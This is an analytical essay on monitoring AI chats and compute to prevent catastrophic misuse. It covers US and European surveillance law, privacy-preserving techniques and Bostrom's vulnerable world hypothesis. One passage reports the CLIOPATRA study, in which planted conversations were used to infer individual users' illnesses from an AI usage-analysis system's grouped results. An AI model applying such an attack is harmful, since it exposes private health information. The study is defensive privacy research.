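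An AI company's classifier usually has no known file to match a conversation against, so an officer who reads a flagged conversation learns far more than the flag revealed. Prosecutors would therefore probably have a stronger legal position if an employee had read the conversation before the company referred it. That review would also prevent some police visits to innocent users.

Companies may also argue that users agreed to searches by accepting the terms of service, but courts disagree about this. One judge held that a customer had consented to Microsoft scanning his stored files. An appeals court found that emails remained private even though the provider's terms allowed it to read them. Another judge considered whether the terms gave clear notice that the company would help the police.

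### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids the companies it covers from disclosing the contents of customers' messages, even to the police, unless an exception applies. An emergency exception allows a company to disclose messages to the government if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception does not require companies to disclose anything, which is one reason the families suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting have to rely on other law.

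The disclosure must be urgent, but the harm need not be imminent, so the exception could cover a slow plot such as growing a pathogen. A planned attack on a power grid would qualify only if the company believed that people could die or be seriously injured. Anthropic's privacy policy also allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property. If the Act covers Anthropic, a disclosure for that reason alone would need a different exception, such as the user's consent.

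The Act may not cover AI companies, since Congress wrote it with email and rented data processing in mind. Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it does. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the traffic between a person's browser and a website as electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end. Some courts have treated search queries as the contents of a communication, and a prompt is much like a query.

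The federal government may agree, since a Homeland Security agent cited the Act when he applied for a warrant for a ChatGPT user's records. Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may just have copied the wording from an email case. The FBI has also used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

The Act protects data held by a storage or processing service only if the company lacks authority to use the contents for other purposes. King and colleagues found that six large developers appeared to train models on customers' conversations by default, so a court might decide that this protection doesn't cover those conversations. The Act's separate protection for services that transmit messages could still apply.

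If neither did, an AI company could voluntarily give the police users' conversations whenever its promises to users allowed it. The Constitution would then be the main limit on what the police could demand. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent for the contents of conversations, while xAI's also mentions subpoenas, which are generally easier to obtain.

### Demands for everyone who typed a prompt

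Investigators sometimes know what a suspect typed but not who the suspect is. A reverse prompt warrant would order an AI company to identify every user who had entered particular words. The Homeland Security warrant sought only one user's account, but agents identified that user by particular prompts. Pfefferkorn infers that OpenAI could probably also list everyone who had entered a given prompt, although the company's policy requires legal demands to clearly identify the accounts they concern.

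Whether a search of people's questions is justified depends largely on the words police search for. If police found an unusual 40-word question in a dead attacker's notes, a search for that exact question might lead to one accomplice. A search for everyone who had asked how anthrax spreads would mostly find students, journalists and worried people. A judge who took the requirement of probable cause seriously should find the second search much harder to approve.

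Both demands would make the company search the conversations of people nobody suspects. In Gorsuch's view, the government had already conducted a search when it made Google look through its users' data to find those near the credit union. If other judges agree, a company that looked through every chat for a phrase would be searching on the government's behalf, even if it handed over only one name. The majority did not decide how probable cause applies to a demand like this.

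Such demands can multiply quickly. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In 2025 it moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, so it no longer had the data to hand over. An AI company could similarly avoid reverse prompt warrants by deleting conversations, but investigators could then no longer trace an attacker's accomplices through their chats.

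### What governments can make cloud providers report

Lu applies this law to proposals that cloud providers should report on their customers' AI training. She published her article in autumn 2025, before the *Chatrie* decision. Her argument has six premises:

1. A provider that inspects customers' data only because the law requires it is probably a government agent. Amazon, Microsoft and Google monitor their machines' performance, but there is no public sign that they examine the models customers train, so they would struggle to show a business reason of their own.
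2. Customers can reasonably expect privacy if they encrypt their data or use confidential computing, which hides the data even from the provider. Encryption is like a lock on a briefcase.
3. The third-party doctrine covers business records, such as payment details and the amount of compute used, but not encrypted content.
4. Customers have not consented to inspection, because the providers' terms leave them in control of their data and don't announce monitoring for the police.
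5. The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak, but the government can require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if the burden is modest. A compute total is such a fact. A provider's opinion about whether a model could assist cyberattacks may not be.
6. Computer code can be a form of speech. Making a provider write a decryption tool would force it to contradict its own promises about privacy, and a tool that opened every customer's data would go far beyond what the government needs to find a few dangerous projects.

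Lu concludes that a duty to report objective compute figures would probably be lawful. Compelled access to encrypted content may violate the Fourth Amendment, and a duty to build decryption tools would probably violate the First.

Her conclusion about compute figures is well supported. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep records of their customers and report large transactions. But in 2015 it struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object first. A know-your-customer law would be legally safer if providers could challenge a demand before handing over records.

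The claim about encryption is easier to dispute. Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting a message is like writing it in an obscure language, and that the Fourth Amendment doesn't stop the police from working out what a text means. Lu answers that a secret key keeps other people out in a way that a language doesn't. The dispute matters less after *Chatrie*, because Kagan's reasoning seems to protect customers' documents whether or not they are encrypted.

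Investigators can still get a warrant for one customer's protected data if they have probable cause. Officials might also argue that AI is a closely regulated industry, in which inspectors can sometimes enter businesses without a warrant. The Supreme Court has accepted that argument for only a few industries, including mining and firearms dealing, and it refused to add hotels in the Los Angeles case.

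The claim about forced speech is probably the weakest part of the argument. The legal scholars Mark Bennett and Kyle Langvardt contend that encryption code that merely makes a machine work is not protected speech. The main encryption rulings Lu cites concerned academics who wanted to publish their code, and the court later withdrew one of those rulings. Lu replies that a provider's encryption also expresses its public commitment to privacy. But by that reasoning, a car maker that advertised its cars' performance could call a rule about braking software forced speech. A 1994 law already requires telephone companies to design their networks so that police can carry out lawful wiretaps, though it doesn't require them to break encryption when only the customer has the key.

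In 2016, the FBI demanded that Apple write software to unlock an attacker's iPhone. Courts came close to settling whether the government could compel Apple to do this, but the FBI got into the phone another way before they could rule.

Lu acknowledges that the facts that are easiest to demand lawfully may reveal little about danger. The November 2026 rule on remote access mainly covers ownership and chip totals, so it largely avoids the constitutional problem, but the information it covers may reveal little about danger.

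### Necessity and proportionality in Europe

European judges spend less time on whether the government has carried out a search. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries including Britain, merely storing information about someone's private life interferes with their rights, even if they gave it to a company voluntarily. The government then has to show that the interference is permitted by a clear law, serves a legitimate aim such as national security, and is necessary and proportionate. A measure can fail this test if a less intrusive one would work nearly as well.

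In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that intelligence agencies may intercept communications in bulk to find unknown threats, provided that safeguards apply throughout, including independent approval at the outset and independent review afterwards. The court found that the British system violated the European Convention on Human Rights because a minister rather than an independent body approved the warrants, applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts could use search terms linked to particular people without prior approval.

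The European Union's highest court has been stricter about laws that make companies store records. In 2014 it struck down an EU law that required telephone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications. In 2020 it allowed general retention for a limited period, subject to independent review, when a country faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". It later distinguished such a threat from the permanent risk of serious crime. Evidence that a group had obtained a dangerous virus would probably meet this standard, but a general belief that AI makes such attacks more likely might not.

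EU data-protection law applies directly to companies, so they need a legal basis to scan chats. They must also collect no more data than they need and delete it when they no longer need it. Preventing serious misuse is a plausible legal basis, but scanning the many conversations that mention someone's health needs a further justification. The Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor what users store or send, though it is unclear how far this covers chatbots.

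The main political fight has been over scanning messages between people. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to scan for child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament's 2023 position limited such orders to people or groups with a suspected link to abuse and excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. In November 2025 the member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their version but wanted to make voluntary scanning permanently legal. Parliament and the governments have to agree on one text before it can become law.

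Voluntary scanning of private messages by messaging companies depends on a temporary exception to EU confidentiality rules. Legislators had extended the exception to 3 April 2026, and without a further extension the companies lose that legal basis. The confidentiality rules protect messages between people, so they probably don't apply in the same way to a conversation with an AI model, which would fall mainly under general data-protection law.

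In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia could not require the messaging service Telegram to decrypt end-to-end encrypted chats, because doing so would weaken security for every user. Britain still lets ministers order companies to keep the ability to remove encryption they have applied. Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new British customers in February 2025, after press reports that it had received such an order.

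### Four measures compared

Few courts have ruled on AI companies or compute, so most of these entries are predictions.

| Measure | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer checks | Probably lawful, as for banks, if providers can challenge demands for their records | Probably lawful if the law limits what providers collect, how long they keep it and who can see it |
| Reporting compute totals | Probably lawful, because the totals are business records and plain facts | Probably lawful, since the totals reveal little about individuals |
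| Scanning chats | Lawful when a company does it for its own reasons; a duty to scan could make the company a government agent | Possible with a legal basis and strict limits; a general duty to scan would be very hard to justify |
| Compelled decryption | A warrant can reach one customer's data if the provider has the key; a duty to build a tool for everyone's data is untested and open to challenge | Targeted orders may be lawful; a duty that weakens encryption for everyone is probably disproportionate |

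## Monitoring that reveals less about the people watched

Legal limits mostly control what officials may do with information they can already get. Engineers can also build a monitor that reveals only the fact it is meant to check. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structured transparency" for systems that enforce an agreed rule about who can learn what, when, and what they can do with it. One of its examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it.

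### Checking one fact about a training run

Suppose a regulator needs to know whether a training run used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. The developer could hand over its machine records, but these would also show how it designed the model and which experiments failed. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. The copy problem is that the developer can't control what happens to the records once the regulator has them. An independent auditor could read them and report only "over" or "under", but then someone has to oversee the auditor, which is the recursive oversight problem.

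Structured transparency has five parts, though not every check needs all of them.

| Part | What it means for the training run | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Nobody outside the company sees the code, data or machine records | The computer that adds up the records leaks them |
| Output privacy | The answer shows only whether the run exceeded the limit | Officials ask about many limits and work out the total |
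| Input verification | The records are genuine and cover every chip | The developer leaves out half its chips |
| Output verification | The regulator can confirm that the sum is correct | The developer alters the program |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the question alone | The regulator adds a question about the training data |

Yes-or-no answers can weaken output privacy, though this is easy to overlook because each answer seems harmless. If officials can choose a new limit each time they ask whether a total exceeds it, ten answers can narrow the total to about a thousandth of the original range.

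When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider could do the calculation and send the regulator only a one-word answer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that the provider would need only non-confidential information, most of which providers already have. However, the regulator would have to trust the provider, and the method wouldn't work for a developer that owns its chips.

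### Studying conversations in groups

Anthropic's Clio is a system for learning how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns a sample of conversations into a list of topics, with the number of conversations about each:

1. A Claude model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups summaries with similar meanings and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts.
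3. Claude writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

In a test, Clio correctly sorted 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations into 20 categories. Its accuracy was 84% on a similar set about harmful subjects. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's tendency to avoid these subjects explains part of the drop, and may also have made the test conversations worse. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so Clio is cheap enough to use on a large scale.

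Clio can find misuse that isn't visible in any single conversation. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although none of the individual conversations broke the rules. Clio also showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

Anthropic removes some of Clio's privacy protections when it looks for misuse. Safety investigators work without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, and they can link results to individual accounts. Anthropic limits this access to a few staff. Even then, Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse".

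Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations but saw only the grouped results. If a researcher's question required Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude would name one even when nothing was wrong. Anthropic admits that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations, so the restriction that protects users can also hide false alarms about them.

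### How private the groups are

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the trial's results and failed. The team did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could learn a particular user's illness from Clio by planting conversations of their own. They built a local copy of Clio and added artificial medical conversations to real public chats. The attack succeeded for up to 65% of the targets with a sample of about 1,000 chats and Alibaba's Qwen models. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, it succeeded for only 2%, but every illness inferred was correct.

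Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the reward, partly because outsiders don't learn the sampling dates until a study is over. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher working on the study, or an acquaintance, could know more than an ordinary outsider. The Imperial team received finished results, so it couldn't have tested an attack that requires planting conversations beforehand. The 2% figure is probably the better guide to Clio's real use, and although it is low, it would still be a serious failure for the people affected. Kairouz works at Google and helped develop a competing system, described below.

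### Differential privacy

Clio relies on Claude to leave out private details. Differential privacy instead gives a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one record. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. A randomised program $M$ is differentially private if, for any two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results $E$,

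$$\Pr[M(x)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in E]+\delta$$

Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) sets the strength of the protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails. If $\delta$ is zero, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and each person contributes one record, adding or removing someone's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^1$, or about 2.72. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the maximum factor is about 1.11. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy but requires more random noise.

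A program can publish a count with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 by adding random noise that averages about one in size. If the number of people asking about a certain toxin rose from 200 to 2,000 in a week, the increase would still be obvious. If the number rose from zero to one, the noise would usually hide the increase.

Differential privacy can therefore reveal trends, but it is designed to prevent anyone from finding any individual, including a dangerous one. Suppose an alarm based on differentially private results sounds 0.1% of the time when a certain plotter is absent from the data. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1, it can sound at most 0.27% of the time when he is present, so it would miss him more than 99.7% of the time. This limit follows from the definition of differential privacy, so better software can't change it.

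The technique also doesn't suit the regulator's check. If each training run is one record, the noise has to be large enough to hide whether any given run took place. The regulator could learn how fast a large industry's total compute was growing, but not whether one developer had exceeded the limit.

Urania, a Google system, applies differential privacy to chatbot conversations. A language model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list, and the software adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model describes each group of conversations from only the group's most common keywords. This model never receives the conversations, so the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on whether it follows instructions. But a new kind of misuse could go unnoticed if it involved few people or if no keyword on the list described it.

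*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to analyse 2.1 million conversations in which people created and edited images with Gemini, Google's AI model. The total $\varepsilon$ was at most 0.04, so one record could change the probability of a result by at most about 4%. The study shows that the technique can describe broad trends on a commercial scale, but it isn't evidence that the technique can detect misuse.

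Users could easily miss two limits of the guarantee. Liu and colleagues count each conversation as a record, so someone with many conversations gets weaker protection. For a person with ten conversations and an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the factor could be as high as $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The guarantee also covers only the published results. The company still has the original conversations, which thieves or investigators could obtain.

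### Secure enclaves and confidential computing

Confidential computing relies on secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that keep their memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it.

For the training-run check, the developer and the regulator would agree on a short program that adds up the operations and compares the total with $10^{26}$. The developer would send encrypted machine records into the enclave. The regulator would receive "over" or "under", with an attestation that the agreed program had produced the answer.

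Large cloud providers already sell the technology. The messaging service Signal has used enclaves since 2017 to find out which of a user's contacts have Signal accounts without its staff seeing the address book.

Enclaves have also failed repeatedly. Foreshadow, an attack published in 2018, extracted secrets from Intel's enclaves, including keys used for attestation. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, attacked newer Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. It requires physical access to the machine, which manufacturers generally don't promise to protect against. That may be acceptable for a hospital that rents a server from a reputable cloud provider, but it is a much bigger problem for the regulator, because a developer that wants to cheat may own the machine.

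An AI company could also run its misuse classifier inside an enclave and show its staff only the flagged conversations. This would protect most users from curious employees, but it wouldn't reduce false alarms, so staff would still read many innocent people's conversations.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and private matching

With a zero-knowledge proof, one party can convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer would first publish a cryptographic commitment to the number of operations each chip performed. A commitment hides the number but prevents the developer from changing it later. The developer would then prove that the hidden numbers add up to less than $10^{26}$.

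Proofs about simple sums are practical, and some cryptocurrencies use them to show that hidden payments balance. Proving that a company trained a model exactly as it claims is much harder. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a model with 10 million parameters. Leading models are many thousands of times larger and take a very large number of steps to train.

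Even a valid proof can be based on false or incomplete records. If the developer leaves out a building full of chips, the remaining numbers may add up to less than the limit, and the proof will still be valid. The regulator would still need attestation, sales records or inspectors to establish that the developer had counted every chip.

Private matching, which cryptographers call private set intersection, lets two organisations find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. An AI company could compare the users its classifiers had flagged with a DNA supplier's list of customers who had placed suspicious orders, and both would learn only which people appeared on both lists. This would provide some of the benefit of combining their records without creating a full profile of every biologist. The technique is mature enough for everyday use. Google's Chrome browser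 has used a related method since 2019 to check whether a user's password has appeared in a data breach.

The matches could still be mostly innocent. Suppose the supplier enters 10,000 harmless customers. If the AI company flags 0.1% of them, the same rate as for other users, there will be ten false matches. But biologists ask more questions about pathogens than most people do, so the company might flag 5% of them, which would produce 500 false matches.

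Private matching also fails if a plotter gives the two companies different names and email addresses. And one company could add thousands of invented suspects to its list to find out who the other's customers are, so an auditor would have to check the lists before the companies compared them.

### Rules for the people who see the results

Someone still has to decide what happens to the people a system flags. A careful programme could give investigators a case number and require a judge's approval before they learned the name. A separate body would decide on any penalty. Officials would delete cleared cases by a fixed date, while independent auditors examined a sample and published the error rate. Once it was safe, officials would tell people they had been flagged, and those people could appeal. The programme would end unless legislators renewed it.

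A rule limiting surveillance can fail when nobody outside the agency checks that it is followed, as happened in the United States. From 2006 a court required the National Security Agency to have a reasonable suspicion about a number before searching its bulk telephone records for it. In January 2009 the court learned that the agency had been comparing new records with an alert list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met that standard. The court then required its own approval for each search, except in emergencies.

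Building a limit into the software seems to work better. In 2021 the FBI changed its search system so that it no longer included data collected under Section 702 by default, and staff had to choose to include it. The FBI made about 3 million searches for Americans' information in the year to November 2021 and about 119,000 the year after. The change doesn't explain the whole fall, because more than half of the earlier searches came from one investigation of Russian hackers.

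Sending reports to a body separate from the police can protect innocent people, but that body needs supervision too. Canadian banks send reports to a financial intelligence agency, which can pass information to the police only if it meets a legal test. An audit by Canada's privacy commissioner found in 2009 that the agency was keeping reports it should never have received, and another found in 2013 that the problem had still not been corrected.

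Deletion rules have had mixed results. After the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2008 that Britain could not keep innocent people's DNA profiles indefinitely, Parliament changed the law and the authorities deleted more than 1.7 million profiles. In January 2022 the European Union's data protection supervisor ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete old data about people with no established link to crime. Within six months, legislators changed the law so that Europol could keep much of it.

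Without notice and a quick appeal, a small mistake can affect someone for years. In 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form incorrectly and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a doctoral student at Stanford University, on the American no-fly list. She didn't win her court case until 2014. In a real biological plot, however, early notice could warn the plotters. A judge could allow a delay and review it regularly, so that investigators couldn't postpone the notice indefinitely.

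Expiry clauses force legislators to reconsider a programme but don't guarantee that it will end. Congress repeatedly extended the law used to collect telephone records in bulk before stopping that collection in 2015. The effect of publishing error rates is harder to judge because surveillance agencies have rarely done so.

### Whether privacy techniques lead to more monitoring

Critics worry that privacy techniques will make people accept monitoring they would otherwise reject. The clearest example is Apple's August 2021 proposal to use private matching to compare each photograph with a list of known child sexual abuse images before an iPhone uploaded it to Apple's servers. Apple would learn nothing about the matches until an account had about 30.

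*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and other security researchers, objected that scanning on people's own devices would open a private space to surveillance, and that governments could later demand that companies search for other material. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022 and later gave a similar reason. The cryptography would have protected users whose photographs didn't match, but it couldn't have stopped a government from adding to the list. It probably also made the plan seem acceptable, since Apple is unlikely to have proposed letting employees look through everyone's phones.

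Supporters can reply that AI companies already collect private conversations and run misuse classifiers on them. King and colleagues found that four of the six companies they studied appeared to include children's chats in training data. That finding concerns training, not safety monitoring, but it shows how much sensitive material the companies already use. If a company will analyse conversations anyway, it is better that employees see only grouped results.

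This reply is convincing when a privacy technique replaces something more intrusive, but it doesn't justify scanning a device that nobody scanned before. Trask and colleagues warn that a company could protect its users' data perfectly and still use what it learned to manipulate them. Legislators could reduce the danger by ending the older form of access when the new one begins. For example, a regulator that can get a reliable "over" or "under" about a training run would lose its right to demand the developer's full records, unless it had specific evidence of cheating.

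## The case for universal surveillance and the objections to it

Legal limits and privacy techniques both rest on the assumption that a society can survive missing a few plotters. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would follow if it couldn't. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed in their effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and he thinks humanity has avoided a black one so far only by luck.

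### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his main example, Bostrom changes this one fact and imagines that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery.

In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If the government banned nuclear physics, the dismissed students would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery. After bombs had destroyed a few cities, officials could confiscate glass and batteries, but they would never find all of them. Even in his optimistic version, Bostrom expects paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous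 digital monitoring.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

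- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. A few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. Surveillance is central to only one of them.

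| Type | Bostrom's example | Source of the danger | Would watching everyone help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Careful people overlook a hidden risk | Very little |
| 1 | Easy nukes | Ordinary people can cause mass destruction | Yes, and it might be essential |
| 2a | A nuclear power can safely strike first | A few powerful states have reasons to attack | Probably not, and it might make war more likely |
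| 2b | A much worse form of global warming | Very many people each do slight damage for private gain | Seldom, because states can penalise polluters afterwards |

A Type 1 technology doesn't have to be easy to use if it is destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

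### The panopticon and the argument for it

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", with deliberately Orwellian names, to show what full surveillance might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and machines check the officers for abuse.

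He says that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of global output. For 8.3 billion people, that is nearly $1.2 trillion a year. He doesn't derive the $140 from the price of any equipment, so it is better read as a target than an estimate.

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. If research continues, someone will probably find an easy way to cause mass destruction.
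2. Some of the people able to use it will want to.
3. Milder measures, such as secrecy and control of materials, won't reliably stop them.
4. Extremely effective policing, based on watching everyone, could stop them.
5. Such a system takes years to build, while a discovery might leave only hours or days, so the system has to exist beforehand.
6. There is therefore a reason to build it, and the reason is stronger the more likely the first premise is.

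Bostrom's case depends on the hypothesis, which he treats as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He calls his conclusion "pro tanto", meaning that it counts in favour of surveillance but other considerations could outweigh it. He also warns that despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, an intolerant majority could leave unpopular people nowhere to hide, and everyone might become more guarded and conventional. He adds that if the wrong group captured a world government, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

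Some critics attack a plan that Bostrom doesn't propose. Maxwell Tabarrok, defending his essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, concedes that Bostrom's argument offers only a reason that other considerations could outweigh, but he still rejects the narrower claim about mass surveillance, which is the one worth testing.

### Are such inventions likely?

The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously but does not accept universal surveillance as the remedy. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", or cheap and simple instructions for causing a catastrophe. Under the roughly opposite view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, such recipes are extremely unlikely to make ruin nearly inevitable, even with today's weak policing and governance.

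Nobody can test either view in the usual way, because both concern all possible future technologies. Nielsen offers examples from physics. The energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, so the price of energy doesn't explain why nuclear weapons are rare. He also imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where nobody has ever seen a fire. Once its inhabitants understood the chemistry, one of them could perhaps set the whole surface alight with an intense spark and a little oxygen. He hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the example makes it more plausible that a civilisation could face such a danger without suspecting it.

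The absence of a black ball so far is only weak reassurance. Nature tries out arrangements of matter at random, while a scientist who understands matter can search directly for a dangerous one. However, Nielsen also points out that a technology's destructive power depends on its surroundings. Defences can therefore turn a black ball into a grey one. For example, fire is less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade, and a virus is less dangerous to people who are immune.

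Biology seems the likeliest source of a Type 1 technology. The laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better on the main outcome suggests that the danger hadn't arrived by mid-2025, but it is weak evidence about the next 50 years. The first premise is plausible, but nobody has a good method for estimating how likely it is to be true.

### How many people would use one?

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder even if they were certain to be punished. At today's world population, that would be over 8,300 people. He cites al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons.

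Airline pilots offer a rough check, because they can already kill hundreds of people in a few minutes. Investigators have attributed four or five airliner crashes since 1990 to a pilot's deliberate actions. If the world had an average of 200,000 airline pilots over that period, this is about one such crash a year for every 1.6 million pilots. The comparison is imperfect, because airlines screen pilots and the ones who caused these crashes may mainly have wanted to die. But it suggests that one in a million isn't absurd.

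Someone who wants to destroy a city may not be able to organise the attack. Aum had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed. Bostrom would reply that a Type 1 technology by definition removes this obstacle, so the second premise is fairly secure if the first is true.

### Could surveillance catch them?

A necklace camera would record laboratory equipment and hand movements, which are better evidence of a plot than a question typed to a chatbot. Whether officers could cope with the false alarms would depend on how often the software raised them. If it wrongly flagged each person once in ten years, officers would receive about 2.3 million alarms a day, and spending ten minutes on each would take about 47,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. If it wrongly flagged each person once a day, perhaps because people often handle knives and chemicals, the system would need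 more than 170 million officers.

Missed attackers are a harder problem. Bostrom doesn't know how many attackers a new technology would need in order to devastate civilisation, and he treats each tenfold range as roughly equally likely. Suppose that 10,000 people would use the technology and that the number needed lies somewhere between one and 10,000. That range covers four tenfold steps, so if $n$ attackers remain free, the share of the risk removed is

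$$\frac{\log_{10}(10{,}000/n)}{4}$$

| Attackers caught | Attackers still free | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 25% |
| 99% | 100 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 75% |

Bostrom uses this reasoning to dismiss attempts to change people's motives, since halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. The same reasoning applies to a surveillance system that misses some people. He says the policing must be extremely reliable, but no existing system for detecting rare crimes comes close to 99.9%. If one attacker were enough to cause the catastrophe, the system would have to miss no more than about one attacker in 14,000 to have an even chance of stopping all 10,000.

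Every country would also have to take part, because attackers could move to one that didn't. Bostrom says a state that refused on grounds of personal freedom would be a "delinquent member of the international community". Governments that took part could still exempt their own weapons scientists. He therefore argues that the world would need strong global governance as well as surveillance. This makes the proposal harder to achieve and more dangerous if it goes wrong.

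### Milder remedies and the need to act early

The third premise is weaker than the second. Bostrom himself recommends several targeted measures, including customer checks by biotechnology suppliers, background checks on laboratory staff, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. He rightly objects that each covers only some dangers, but a society that doesn't know which danger it faces could adopt many such measures before it put a camera on everyone.

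In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes two more measures. The first is a map of possible technologies, so that researchers could steer away from dangerous ones before anybody developed them. The second is more effort to stop people from joining the apocalyptic residual, and to bring back those who have. Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, comes to despise humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death, and she invites aliens to invade. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule creates such people, so oppressive surveillance might produce more of the attackers it is supposed to catch.

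He cites a novel and scholarship on totalitarianism as evidence for this vicious circle, but gives no measurements of how often it happens. A good map of black balls could also backfire by showing attackers where to look. Bostrom makes a similar point about risk assessment in general. A map might still help a small group of research funders decide what not to pay for.

*The Adaptability Dividend* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, accepts that technology is giving individuals more destructive power, but rejects the "Zero-Tolerance State" and argues that free societies survive by adapting. It points out that mass surveillance didn't prevent terrorist attacks in Boston and Paris, though a list of failures can't show how many attacks surveillance stopped. Adaptation is a good answer to attacks that a society can survive and learn from, but a poor one to a pathogen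 that kills billions at its first release, unless defences such as clean indoor air are already in place.

The fifth premise creates a difficulty. Bostrom suggests that governments could build the system early and leave most of it unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky even if nobody intends to activate it. He argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic. That is possible, but it assumes that the careful builders would still be in charge when the panic came.

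### How people change when someone may be watching

One burden of surveillance is that people stop doing some things. Researchers could compare behaviour before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about the National Security Agency.

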